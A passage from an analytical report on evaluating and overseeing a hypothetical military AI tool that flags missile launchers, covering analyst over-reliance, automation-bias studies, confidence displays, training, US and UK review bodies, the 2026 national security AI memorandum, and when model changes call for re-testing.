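The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Those with more favourable attitudes towards AI were less likely to correct its errors. A survey of analysts' attitudes may therefore help to identify those who need more training, but it can't measure how often they accept mistakes.

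### Counting accepted and rejected advice

Over-reliance is the share of the tool's wrong advice that analysts accept. Under-reliance is the share of its right advice that they reject. Suppose the tool answers the question "Is there a launcher at this depot?" for 100 depots and is right about 80, while analysts working alone are right about 75. On a yes-or-no question, an analyst who rejects a wrong answer automatically gives the right one, so

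team accuracy = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o),

where a is the tool's accuracy, u is under-reliance and o is over-reliance.

| Analysts accept | Right advice accepted, of 80 | Wrong advice rejected, of 20 | Team right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of right advice, 60% of wrong | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| 95% of right advice, 90% of wrong | 76 | 2 | 78 |
| 88% of all advice, right or wrong | 70 | 2 | 73 |

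The team in the top row does better than either the tool or the analysts alone. The team in the middle row does worse than the tool alone but better than the analysts alone, so a vendor could still truthfully advertise an improvement. The analysts in the top and bottom rows both accept 88 in 100 answers, but their accuracy differs by 11 points. They would look the same in a log that records only how often analysts click "accept".

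The team beats the tool only if analysts reject more wrong answers than right ones. In the example, if they reject 5% of the tool's right answers, they lose four, so they have to catch at least five of its 20 errors. If the vendor improved the tool until it was right 95 times in 100, the same 5% would be almost five answers, and analysts would have to catch all five remaining errors.

The definitions also apply to the first invented trial, where analysts rejected three of the detector's 18 correct marks (17% under-reliance) and accepted 10 of its 100 false ones (10% over-reliance). The detector also left two launchers unmarked, and the analysts reported neither. An unmarked tile is advice too, so the analysts accepted wrong advice both times. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, acting on a wrong alert, from errors of omission, failing to act because no alert came. Testers should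 count them separately, since people who have learned to doubt a detector's marks may still trust it when it marks nothing.

Testers can also record how often analysts check the tool's output. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a simulated task in which a system reports whether satellite data show troop movements, and participants can choose to review the data behind each report. The system is right 67% or 84% of the time, and participants aren't told which. People whose trust matches the system's reliability should review the data more often when it is right less often.

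### Agreement is not always reliance

An analyst may agree with the tool simply because both reached the same answer, so agreement alone does not show trust. This matters when interpreting studies such as *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, in which Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), including a researcher from Dstl, asked 295 people online to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from other people, which was right half the time. Participants with AI guidance agreed with it in 30.5 of 40 cases (76%) when it was right and 17.9 of 40 (45%) when it was wrong.

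People seem to have moved towards the guidance whether it was right or wrong, although Pearson and colleagues conclude that they used it strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. People who judged such faces without guidance were right about 67% of the time, so they would have matched right guidance in 67% of cases and wrong guidance in 33% without reading it. People given the guidance matched it in 76% and 45% of cases, which are both higher rates with no wider a gap between them. The accuracy of people given the guidance, 66%, was no better than that of people without it.

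The scoring rule therefore has to account for cases where the analyst and the tool agree. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), participants chose areas for police patrols with an AI assistant. The researchers scored calibrated trust in two ways, which differed mainly in whether they counted the rounds where the person and the AI agreed. For the launcher tool, the unaided half of the crossover shows what analysts would have answered without it.

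### Cadets, civilians and radiologists

*What is Human in Judgment?* provides the best military evidence on over-reliance, from an aircraft-identification experiment at the US Military Academy. The experiment tested 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The AI's advice was right or wrong at random. Cadets averaged 0.61 and civilians 0.59 on a trust scale from 0 to 1, but their behaviour differed much more. When the advice was wrong and the aircraft was clear enough to check, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8% of cases and civilians in 18%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, trust and knowledge of AI. Trust scores didn't significantly predict who would make this mistake.

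The study's more prominent figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all trials, including those where the advice was right. It also reports that both groups rejected right advice about 45% of the time, which is hard to believe as a measure of under-reliance. The cadets' 516 trials appear to be all their easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice would have been right in about half of them. If so, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine-tenths of the right advice, though they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The count probably includes trials where the cadet's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change.

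Military education may not explain the whole difference between the groups. The civilians answered in 2022. They scored only 52% during practice, about what guessing would give, so they had more reason to defer to advice. The cadets were also not working intelligence analysts.

The cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they were told it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished the two. The researchers count this in the cadets' favour, but the advice was equally likely to be right under either label. If the ministry tells its analysts that the launcher tool is "extensively tested" when nobody has tested it in snow, conscientious analysts may be the most likely to accept its errors in snow.

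The civilians came from an earlier study by two of the same researchers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. People with the least background in AI switched their answers in response to AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate what they know. But they counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve doesn't show who follows bad advice. The later study found no significant link between AI background and accepting wrong advice, although it had far fewer participants and tested only for a straight-line relationship.

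Professional experience gives limited protection against trusting a tool too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

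These rates vary too much for a ministry to borrow one for its own tool. It has to plant errors in the tool's output and measure how often analysts accept them, and the number it plants affects the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites earlier research in which people over-relied more on consistently accurate automation than on automation of varying accuracy. If testers plant errors in half of the launcher trial's 240 aided cases, analysts may become warier than in normal use. If they plant errors in one case in 20, they get only 12 chances to observe over-reliance. A sensible compromise is to plant a few errors a month in routine exercises, after long runs of correct output.

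### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

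When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one experiment, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. At classifying birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

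Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their work in October 2026 with *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some of the coding may be wrong. Still, the pattern recurred in an almost entirely different set of studies. The results vary so widely that the average can't predict how any one tool will do.

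A ministry that requires a person to approve every report can't use the tool without an analyst, so it may care mostly about how much better analysts do with the tool than without it. It should still measure the tool's accuracy on its own, because a team that does worse than its tool on yes-or-no questions is rejecting more right answers than wrong ones. That may be acceptable if the errors the team catches are the dangerous ones. For example, an analyst who rejects five correctly identified launchers and one school mislabelled as a launcher lowers the team's accuracy, but may have done what the ministry wanted.

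### Displayed confidence

Confidence scores could help analysts decide when to overrule a tool. Suppose the tool gives 60 of its 100 answers a high score and is right about 57 of them, and gives the other 40 a low score and is right about 23. Analysts who accept the high-scoring answers and judge the other cases themselves, with their usual 75% accuracy, would be right in 57 + 30 = 87 cases, compared with 80 if they accepted every answer. But if the weather changes and the scores no longer separate good answers from bad, the same rule gives 48 + 30 = 78, even if the tool is still right 80% of the time. The rule also works less well if analysts tend to struggle with the same cases the tool gets wrong.

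The 2024 meta-analysis found that displaying an AI system's confidence made no significant difference on average. This may be partly because people respond to how sure a system sounds, regardless of how accurate it has been. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of cybersecurity tasks, some participants abandoned a correct first answer because a language model confidently gave a wrong one, and others ignored correct advice that was worded tentatively. The launcher tool's drafting model could cause both problems through its wording.

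Testers can find out whether analysts learn to correct for misleading confidence scores by using the design in *Learning to Trust* (2026). Participants judge whether an AI's answers are right while its confidence scores are accurate, too high, too low or reversed. They can do well only by learning from experience how the scores relate to the AI's accuracy.

### Explanations

An explanation may help an analyst spot a mistake, or it may just make the advice more persuasive. *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Generative AI adds to the risk because, as *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* points out, a fluent explanation may seem credible even when its reasoning is weak.

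An experiment that reports only accuracy can miss that explanations lead analysts to accept more of the tool's wrong advice. Suppose the tool is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, analysts accept 85% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, so they are right in 76 cases (68 where they accept right advice and 8 where they reject wrong advice). With explanations, they accept 95% of its right advice and 90% of its wrong advice, so they are right in 78 cases (76 + 2). Accuracy rises by two points, but analysts catch two of the tool's errors instead of eight.

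The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but not with beating the better of the person and the AI. The researchers stress that such associations don't establish a cause. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested having a language model analyse another AI's advice for the person deciding. The analyses didn't significantly change people's accuracy or reliance, whether they appeared all at once or one by one.

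For the launcher tool, the most useful explanation is probably one the analyst can check, such as the enlarged image beside yesterday's, with both dates. A paragraph on why the vehicle resembles a launcher would be harder to check and might convince the analyst even when the vehicle is a tanker.

### Standard words for uncertainty

American intelligence reports follow a directive, ICD 203, that assigns probability ranges to words. "Likely" or "probable" means 55–80%, "unlikely" 20–45% and "very unlikely" 5–20%. A drafting tool could use the same list, but only if someone has measured how often its statements are true. In the laboratory test, 8% of the launcher detector's alerts were right overall, and 33% in the desert. Under the directive, an unreviewed alert is therefore "very unlikely" to be a launcher on average and "unlikely" to be one even in the desert, so a draft that turns raw alerts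 into "two probable launchers" uses "probable" incorrectly. In the first invented trial, 15 of the 25 reports that analysts approved (60%) were right, so "probable" would have been fair for those.

Imagery analysts also use "probable" as a grade of identification. A language model that has learned from both kinds of report may mix the two meanings. The ministry should pick one meaning for the tool, print the percentage range beside the word, and have testers count how often statements with each word turn out to be true.

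There seems to be no published experiment on whether this vocabulary helps analysts rely on AI more accurately. Evidence from neighbouring fields is mixed. Navy sonar operators must attach a standard confidence rating to each detection, because the ratings help determine what the navy sends to investigate. Smith and colleagues found that operators' confidence tracked their accuracy less well as they tired. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that radiology residents who changed their confidence but not their reading after seeing the AI's output mostly said they did so because they trusted the AI. An intelligence analyst who did the same might upgrade "possible" to "probable" without having seen anything new in the image. Testers can catch this by recording the analyst's wording before and after the tool's output appears.

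### Training on known failures

Kamali and colleagues gave intelligence analysts a 30-minute class, and the results suggest that short training with examples can work. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics gained about 9 points and those with more than a year's experience gained about 2, though each group had only about ten people. But the class taught analysts to recognise fake images, and nobody has shown that a similar class would teach them when to overrule a detector.

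Training can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Kamali and colleagues describe earlier research in which training improved people's detection of synthetic faces by nearly 20 points but made them 5 points worse at recognising real ones. An analyst who has just watched 50 of the launcher tool's mistakes may start rejecting its correct marks too. The class should therefore include examples of correct marks, and testers should measure both over-reliance and under-reliance afterwards.

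Telling people about a weakness may not be enough. Kamali and colleagues cite a study in which written checklists of visual clues, without pictures or feedback, brought no significant improvement. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examined how learning of a model's limitations affects lay users. The experimental conditions significantly affected how closely users' trust during the task matched the model's performance in only three of six analyses. An hour with snowy images, including some that the detector got wrong, would probably help analysts more than a line about snow in the launcher tool's manual.

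### Committing to a view first

In daily work as well as in tests, the ministry could make analysts record their own judgement before the tool's box appears. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that the most effective measures against automation bias encourage people to verify outputs independently, and committing first does this directly. The paper's experiment can't show how much the step helps, because every participant committed first, though the civilians still took a good deal of wrong advice.

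Committing first could also increase under-reliance, since people may defend an answer they have already given. And it takes time. The launcher tool is useful partly because analysts can't look at every tile, so the ministry couldn't ask them to judge all 10,000 unaided. It could require a first judgement only for tiles whose reports might feed a target list and for a random sample of others, including unmarked ones. To see whether this is worthwhile, testers could have half the analysts commit first and show the other half the boxes immediately, then compare both error rates and the time taken.

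A cheaper change is to make rejecting advice as easy as accepting it. In the experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort. A screen that lets analysts approve a box with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it encourages over-reliance.

### Analysts as handlers

Wood argues that people who work with opaque AI should act less like tool users and more like military dog handlers. A handler can't see how a dog reaches a decision, but learns from long experience with it when it is likely to misbehave. Wood therefore puts familiarity ahead of transparency. AI handlers should be present while the system trains, see its data and its mistakes, and try to trick it. They should also help diagnose its failures after use and have a say in how it is retrained. Because they decide when to let it act, they are responsible for what it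 does.

Wood reports no experiment to support the argument and writes mainly about weapons. The closest support comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, where operators who had worked with Maven's algorithms for years switched them off when they noticed accuracy falling. Analysts who spent a week trying to fool the launcher detector with nets and tankers would probably know its weaknesses better than analysts who read its system card.

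The analogy has limits, several of which Wood acknowledges. A dog makes a mistake in one place, while a networked AI can repeat it across many units. Soldiers can also become attached to machines, and Wood cites one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Lack of feedback seems a more serious problem for an intelligence tool. A dog's handler usually finds out quickly that the dog was wrong, but an analyst may never learn that the detector missed a launcher under a net. An update can also change a model overnight, leaving the analyst familiar only with the old version. And if handlers bear the responsibility, a junior analyst could take the blame for a fault that only the vendor could have found.

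Analysts may over-rely on the tool more as they get used to it, because months of correct output give them less reason to check. The ministry can test this by planting the same kinds of error in the analysts' second week and again after six months. If the analysts catch more errors the second time, without rejecting more of the tool's correct marks, they have learned from using the tool when to doubt it.

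## Who decides that the evidence is enough

After these tests, the ministry may have a system card, a laboratory report, the results of an operator trial and a count of the planted errors that analysts missed. The launcher tool can't go to the border until somebody reads this evidence and accepts the remaining risk. That person relies on others to test the tool and review the results, so it matters who those people work for.

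The manager of the programme that bought the tool knows it best but has the most to lose from a bad result, because superiors judge programme managers largely on cost and schedule. A manager can distort the evidence without lying, by choosing which results count. Suppose an inadequate tool has a 20% chance of passing any one trial by luck. If the manager can order a new trial after every failure and reports only the last result, the tool has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). A tester outside the programme would report every attempt.

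### Testers, reviewers and signatories

| Body | What it does | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Tests its own product and supplies the records | Its owners |
| US programme office | Buys the tool, arranges much of the testing and asks for approval to field it | The armed service's purchasing chief |
| US service test agencies | Run formal operational tests with serving users | The service's senior leaders |
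| Pentagon's operational test office | Approves test plans for the programmes on its list and reports the results | The defense secretary and Congress |
| Pentagon's chief digital and AI office | Writes AI policy and guidance, and offers tools and training | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| UK responsible AI senior officers | Make sure their organisation has processes for applying the ethical principles | Their own organisation |
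| UK AI Ethics Advisory Panel | Advises on policy and discusses real cases | The ministry, which need not take the advice |

The service test agencies are separate from the programme office, but their service may want the tool as much as the programme manager does, so the operational test office is outside the services. Federal law also keeps a contractor's employees out of the operational test of a major system, except in jobs they would do in combat.

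The chief digital and AI office leads the adoption of AI across the department and also oversees whether people adopt it responsibly, two jobs that can conflict. Officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI Division was meant to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers. The head of the office reported to the deputy defense secretary until August 2025, when the department put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the office. The department leaves implementation to its components, such as the military services and defence agencies, so the office doesn't approve individual tools.

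An American version of the launcher tool could need several signatures. One official would give it security approval to run on a network, another would accept it from the vendor, and a commander would allow staff to use it. Each might assume that someone else had checked whether the detector works in snow. The assurance case can prevent this by naming the official who accepted each claim, so that nobody mistakes a signature for network security for a signature that the detector works in snow.

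Seventeen British defence organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, have each nominated a responsible AI senior officer. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". These officers make sure their organisations have processes, training and ways to escalate concerns, and they can delegate much of this work to experts. Project teams manage most risks locally, and risk owners escalate the more serious ones. An officer's annual statement therefore gives evidence about how an organisation manages AI in general, but very little about any particular detector.

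These officers work for the organisations they report on, and the ministry also expects them to champion AI use. Their statements must rest on evidence that auditors can check, which is a useful safeguard. But the ministry's published summary does not give the number of projects the officers changed, delayed or stopped. Without such figures, it is hard for an outsider to judge the ministry's claim that governance in each organisation matches its level of AI activity. The ethics panel is more independent, with members from universities, industry and civil society, including some critics. It met ten times between 2021 and October 2025, too few to review every project even if that were its job.

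The ministry reports early success with working-level responsible AI officers, who can take a concern straight to the senior officer. For the launcher tool, such an officer might work in the border headquarters and collect reports of strange output. This would probably catch more faults than requiring another senior signature.

### Which reviews the law requires

American law requires an operational test before a major weapon programme goes into full production. Analytic software that a headquarters buys by subscription or through a prototype agreement probably isn't a major programme, so the requirement wouldn't apply. The Pentagon's own rules apply more broadly, but officials can waive them. Under the January 2026 strategy, a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.

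The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review when the need is urgent, but cannot waive the legal review. The table applies these rules to an American version of the launcher tool.

| Review | Source of the duty | Does it cover the launcher tool? | Can officials waive it? |
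|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test before full production | Federal law | Probably not, unless the tool belongs to a major programme | Not through the waiver board |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Not while it only informs people | Yes |
| Operational test of AI under Manual 5000.101 | Pentagon policy | The detector, if the tool gets a formal operational test, but not the drafting model | Yes |
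| Responsible AI toolkit | Voluntary guidance | Only if the team chooses to use it | No waiver needed |
| Limits on surveillance | The Constitution and federal law | Yes, if its data cover Americans | No |

For most analytic tools, officials decide how much testing is enough. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing part of this gap by treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a single weapon system. If the Pentagon did so, it would be much harder to keep a tool that feeds target lists out of the weapons reviews.

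It is hard to decide when a review should be compulsory. The launcher detector is the same software whether its boxes direct drones or missiles, so a rule based on the product would either cover both uses or miss both. Vendors would also have a reason to call everything "decision support". A simpler rule would require a review as soon as a commander wants to put a tool's output on a target list. Officials could still avoid the review by keeping the boxes off the official list while targeting staff looked at them on another screen, so testers would need access to the logs.

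### How many people are left to check

The operational test office has far fewer civilian staff than it did in early 2025. That May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to reduce its workforce and eliminate functions that duplicated others or that the law didn't require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff had to take on more of the 173 programmes on the office's 2025 oversight list, including some in fields they didn't know. It also reports that they lost access to test data for about two months when the department stopped work on a support contract, and that they had fewer secure rooms in which to examine classified material.

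GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also feared that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition. These concerns came from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and the GAO summary names no weapon as an example. There is stronger evidence that the office could not cover 173 programmes properly. In June 2026 it was analysing its workload after questions from Congress.

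GAO's report is about weapon systems, but the staff cuts matter for analytic tools too, because the office that was cut also approved the manual on testing AI. That manual still does not cover generative tools, and anyone who extends it to the launcher tool's drafting model will have to do so with a smaller staff.

AI oversight is also short of staff. In its October report, GAO counted seven vacancies among the ten responsible AI posts and 29 unfinished actions out of 64. It also surveyed one project from each of ten defence components. Four projects had requirements out of line with the tenets, and officials on three were unsure about later monitoring. Most of the components had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some of the projects were at an early stage, as GAO's Alissa Czyz told KJZZ. The uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying, because monitoring is most useful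 when engineers build it in from the start.

Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the AI office was restructuring. They had also stopped convening the department's working council on responsible AI for several months because they were busy with generative AI guidance and government-wide work on risk. Military Times reports that during this gap, four components ran into problems that they thought more collaboration could have eased. Such a council can settle differences in how components read the same guidance, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

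The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the division's staffing, but it may not do so quickly. In an earlier review, GAO recommended that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed, and in 2024 it planned to finish coding the new work roles by September 2026, but it had given GAO no further information by September 2025. The recommendation was still open in October 2026, when GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry it out.

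Britain has a similar shortage of qualified people, and its defence organisations also want more consistent contract terms. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that organisations without enough expertise may duplicate one another's work and frustrate suppliers, and that staff may then not adopt the tools.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's January strategy requires the department to deploy leading AI models within 30 days of their public release. A team could run many automated tests on a new drafting model in that time, but it could hardly complete the hypothetical operator trial, in which the analysts practise for two weeks before any result counts. NGA, the imagery agency, allows 90 days just to review a vendor's model for accreditation.

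The strategy also changed what the department means by responsible AI, which a 2021 memo had described as a way of putting the department's ethical principles into practice. According to GAO, the strategy clarified that responsible AI means using models free from vendors' usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications. It also made a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it, and ordered staff to measure how new AI affects the mission. That measurement is useful because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a tool helps. But a team could meet all these requirements without measuring how often its tool mistakes a tanker for a launcher.

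### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four "pillars":

- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff without delay.
- Adaptation: they should use commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build or customise their own where commercial products don't suit the mission.
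- Assurance: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them rigorously.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain answerable for this.

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that hosts the model on its own servers would have trouble complying, because it could always turn them off.

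This rule also means that the government must always have an official available to approve withdrawals and repairs. If the vendor discovers that its drafting model sometimes leaves a depot out of the report, it can warn the headquarters, but it can't withdraw or repair the model until an official agrees. If nobody with that authority is on duty at the weekend, analysts will keep using a model that the vendor knows is faulty.

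The White House policy requires agency heads, where the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against it, including subcontractors. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, for instance for testing, but must report each one in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. A launcher vendor could therefore lose the developer of its drafting model over a dispute unrelated to launchers. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become contract requirements.

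The memorandum's definitions are useful to a tester. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, so the launcher tool would need a test in unfamiliar weather. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it, so the tool would also need a working log of its errors. But the memorandum sets no pass marks and doesn't name an independent body to judge the results.

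Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The White House withdrew the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance, which had required risk assessments and realistic tests for high-impact uses. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismisses the new commitments to civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That seems too strong for the ban on unlawful surveillance, which restates duties that courts can enforce. The criticism is fairer for testing, because the White House withdrew the old guidance before its replacement was ready.

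### What the government had issued by December

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems had the same deadline to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the administration re-established that committee only in June. The defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI.

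No public version of the weapons directive or the test methods seems to have appeared by early December. The directive was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Even so, officials may have met the deadline for the test methods, because the White House asked only that they submit them to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Publication would come after their review, and only "where appropriate", so parts may stay classified. Until vendors and testers can read the methods, they can't design tools or trials around them.

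In October, NSA (2026) and its partners advised organisations on preparing for and managing AI-related incidents. This advice is useful after something goes wrong but doesn't help anyone decide whether a tool is ready. The Pentagon's instruction on software development, in force since 8 September, covers AI-written code. It requires developers to treat such code as unverified, a person to approve any change to safety-critical functions, and teams to record which models and data sets they used to write or test the software (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). These rules would suit AI-written intelligence reports too. In BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, officials familiar with military AI described no comparable common framework for verifying what AI tools produce.

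### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also does harm. If the launcher tool could have found a missile before it was fired, a year of testing may cost lives. Hegseth said in a September speech, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* also reports that drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. The estimate shows how quickly cheap technology can change a war, but drones differ from analytic software, and Ukraine's success with them doesn't show which tests a department could safely skip. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the lives lost because an analytic tool arrived late.

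The invented trial can help estimate the effects of a delay. Analysts reported six more launchers with the tool than without it, and nine more false alarms. If every day were like the trial, a six-week delay would mean 252 fewer launcher reports and 378 fewer false alarms. A headquarters that only sends drones to look would lose a great deal by waiting, while one that strikes whatever is reported might avoid hundreds of attacks on the wrong vehicles. However, the ministry could not make these estimates without a trial.

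Supporters also argue that real use reveals more than testing, and Maven's history supports them in part. Its flickering labels became a known problem only when analysts in Somalia used the software, and the 18th Airborne Corps improved its tools through years of work with developers. But the corps did most of that work in exercises, where mistakes did little harm and somebody knew the right answer. This is good evidence for giving users unfinished tools early, but much weaker evidence for using those tools in operations before they are tested.

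Using the tool in operations also reveals only some of its errors, because drones check the places that analysts report, not the ones they miss. A headquarters could use the tool for months and conclude that its only fault was raising too many false alarms.

### The case for testing first

Opponents reply that a bad first experience can waste more time than a test takes. The analysts who abandoned Maven in Somalia returned only with individual help that a department couldn't give every unit. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The Pentagon long justified its responsible AI work as a way to speed up adoption, and the UK Ministry of Defence reports that its policy has helped teams proceed with more confidence. These statements are plausible and come from people who run or study such programmes,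 but neither department has published a comparison of adoption with and without the reviews.

The harm that opponents fear nearly happened in spring 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reported that a document circulated across the US military during the war with Iran claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot to interpret information about the ship from public sources and classified signals intelligence, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into a standard intelligence format. According to BOL News, aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.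 One source said the report "almost started a war".

The second use of the chatbot may have done as much damage as the first. Readers take a standard format as a sign that a claim has been through the usual process, and a false claim in that format looks the same as a sound one. A person caught the error by going back to the sources, which shows that checking works, but the check came at almost the last possible moment.

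Testing the model might not have prevented this, because the model could have passed every laboratory test and still made the mistake once. A fielding decision that specified permitted uses and required a second analyst to open the original intelligence before any such report left the command would have been more likely to stop it. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that nobody has disclosed which verification procedures applied before the report went out, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the information. The account comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't comment.

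On 21 September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate this episode and the strike on the school in Minab. They accused the agencies of putting the adoption of AI and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. All three are Democrats criticising a Republican administration. The ship report supports their charge more directly than the Minab strike does, because it contained an error that the AI introduced, whereas officials blame the strike mainly on old data and misplaced confidence in Maven. Neither case shows whether analysts make such mistakes more often with AI than without it, because nobody has published either rate.

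In a June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), also a Democratic senator, had similarly asked what would reduce the risks if the new directive on autonomous weapons sped up fielding or shortened testing. The same question applies to analytic tools, where officials can already shorten most tests without changing any directive.

The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that without proper assurance it might use a system too soon, while it is unsafe, or too late, after missing valuable opportunities. A ministry can reduce both risks by approving one use at a time. For the launcher tool, it could allow drone tasking after the laboratory tests and a short trial, send some drones to places where the tool reported nothing to look for missed launchers, and keep the boxes off target lists until the full operator trial is complete. If an official waives part of that trial, the White House's terms for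 exceptions to its contract rule are a sensible model. The official would have to record the waiver in writing within 30 days, and it would expire within a year.

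## When test results stop applying

Suppose that in March the official approves the launcher tool for drone tasking. The tests behind that decision covered one version of the detector, one version of the drafting model and images from one winter. By September either model may have changed, new images may look different from the test images, and the headquarters may be using the tool for jobs the tests didn't cover.

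### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Signal that should trigger a re-test | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor or the model developer replaces a model | A new version number or model name | The ministry staff who install software, or the vendor if it hosts the model |
| The vendor changes the standing instructions or filters | A fixed set of questions, run every night, starts to give different answers | The ministry's testers |
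| The images, the season or the enemy's methods change | Drones confirm fewer of the reports, or the number of marks jumps or drops | The drone unit and the analysts |
| Staff find a new use | Requests or exports outside the approved uses | Whoever reviews the logs |

A new model is the easiest change to notice, and a frequent one in the United States. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's tools in March, then added Grok and ChatGPT to its generative AI portal beside Gemini in August. Results from testing Gemini do not apply to the other two. The 30-day rule for new models will probably keep such changes frequent.

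A vendor may change a model's instructions without changing its version number. For example, the vendor might tell the drafting model to be brief, and the model might stop including the date of the image. Even if the contract requires notice of changes, the vendor may not count one added sentence as a change. Testers would catch the problem with the nightly questions if they check facts such as the date and the source rather than the wording, which varies from run to run.

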